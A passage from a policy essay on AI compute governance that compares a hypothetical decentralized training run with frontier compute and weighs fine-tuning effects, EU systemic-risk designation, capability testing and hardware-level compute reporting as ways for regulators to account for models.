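The invented cap makes decentralized runs look more important than they currently are. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and all of Covenant-72B's training took 4.8 × 10²³, or 1.3 percent as much. If the same network had instead secretly used that compute to continue training the Llama model, the model's total would have risen to 3.85 × 10²⁵. A 30 percent error in Meta's figure would equal the compute of about 24 Covenant-72B runs.

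Under a cap near the frontier, an accountant with limited time should therefore start by improving the figures for the base models, since leaving out every known decentralized run would hardly change the totals. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, whether a model is legal can depend on a run like B, but also on a modest error in the estimate for its base.

This comparison covers only FLOP, and post-training can improve a model far more than its share of the compute suggests. Fine-tuning the invented base model with 1 percent of its original compute would add 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, too little to change the rounded total. If that fine-tuning improved the model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, as in the estimates that Heim and Koessler cite, the model would perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at least on the tasks that improved.

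Pistillo and Villalobos also cite three families of models, Bloomz, Flan and Minerva, that improved substantially after fine-tuning with less than 10 percent of their original compute. The UL2R method greatly improved performance on practical tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent. These results are several years old, and Pistillo and Villalobos think that fine-tuning mostly improves narrow skills and rarely adds general ones. Reasoning models have since made that view harder to defend.

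Run B is therefore too small to have a worrying effect on the ledger's total, but its size doesn't justify assuming that model B is no more capable than its base. Even an exact FLOP count wouldn't settle this, because it doesn't measure what the training achieved.

### Testing published models

A regulator can instead test what a model can do. Anyone can download model B and test it without knowing who trained it, what it started from or whether the base model's compute counts once or twice. Tests also work on merged and distilled models, and on a pair of models that take each other's answers as input.

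Under European law, the European Commission can already designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the compute threshold, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of the most advanced models. That standard rises as those models improve, so a model like B would probably never meet it. A cap meant to keep all models below a certain level of ability would need tests with a fixed pass mark.

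Designation also depends on a named provider. Under the guidelines, the provider of a model designated for its capabilities must comply as soon as the European Commission informs it of the decision. Model B has no named provider to inform, so its designation, like its total, would matter mainly to hosts and to companies that want to build the model into a product.

Timing is a more serious weakness, because testers need a trained model, and by the time they can download model B, so can everyone else. Heim and Koessler point out that a compute estimate made in advance lets regulators require precautions, such as better cybersecurity, while the model is still in training. Testing the base model also doesn't reliably predict what further training will do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until performance jumped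 at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Other researchers attribute such jumps partly to tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers, but a regulator may care only about whether the model gets the right answer.

A model can also pass a test and then improve when the next group fine-tunes it. Testers could allow for this by doing some fine-tuning themselves. At the price Pistillo and Villalobos use, about $100 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, adding 1 percent to the invented base model's compute would cost about $9,000. That is affordable for one model but not for every model on Hugging Face. Testers could use the ledger to choose, for example by testing any model whose range of possible compute reaches the cap. This would miss a small model with unusually good post-training, so they would also need to pick some models at random or follow up on user reports.

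### Accounts for hardware

Another option is to keep a second set of accounts for chips, using the hardware reports that Aguirre proposes in *Keep the Future Human*. These accounts count each operation when it happens, so merging models does not complicate the count. For the invented family, hardware owners would report a total of 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and M would add almost nothing.

These reports also cover people who can't be named in the model's ledger. Contributors may know one another only by pseudonym, but a cloud company knows who rents its machines. A limit per owner would still achieve little. If 60 machines had shared run B equally, each would have performed 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is far too little to justify restricting anybody.

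An accountant also could not find run B by comparing the world's hardware reports with the ledger. The 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counts could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year at 30 percent of their rated speed, and run B would use less than a millionth of that. Much of the rest goes into answering users, and the accountant would have to know that amount almost exactly before such a small gap could be evidence of an unrecorded run.

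Volunteers would also fall below Aguirre's threshold for the strictest checks. He proposes stronger verification for hardware in clusters that have high-speed connections and can perform 10¹⁸ operations per second. Eight B200s, the minimum for a contributor to Covenant-72B, can perform less than a fiftieth of that, and ordinary internet links between contributors wouldn't make them one high-speed cluster.

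Aguirre's proposed reports would be more useful if each one also named the run the hardware had worked on. The run could have an identifier calculated from its starting weights, so that the accountant could add up the contributors' reports and link the sum to the base. Sixty reports of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP would give 1.2 × 10²³ for run B even if its organizer never came forward. Everyone would have to report work done rather than hardware capacity, and a contributor who only generated rollouts might not know that the rollouts were for training. Cloud companies could collect the identifiers from their customers. People with graphics cards at home would have to file their own reports, and those who joined run B because it asked for no names would be the least likely to do so.
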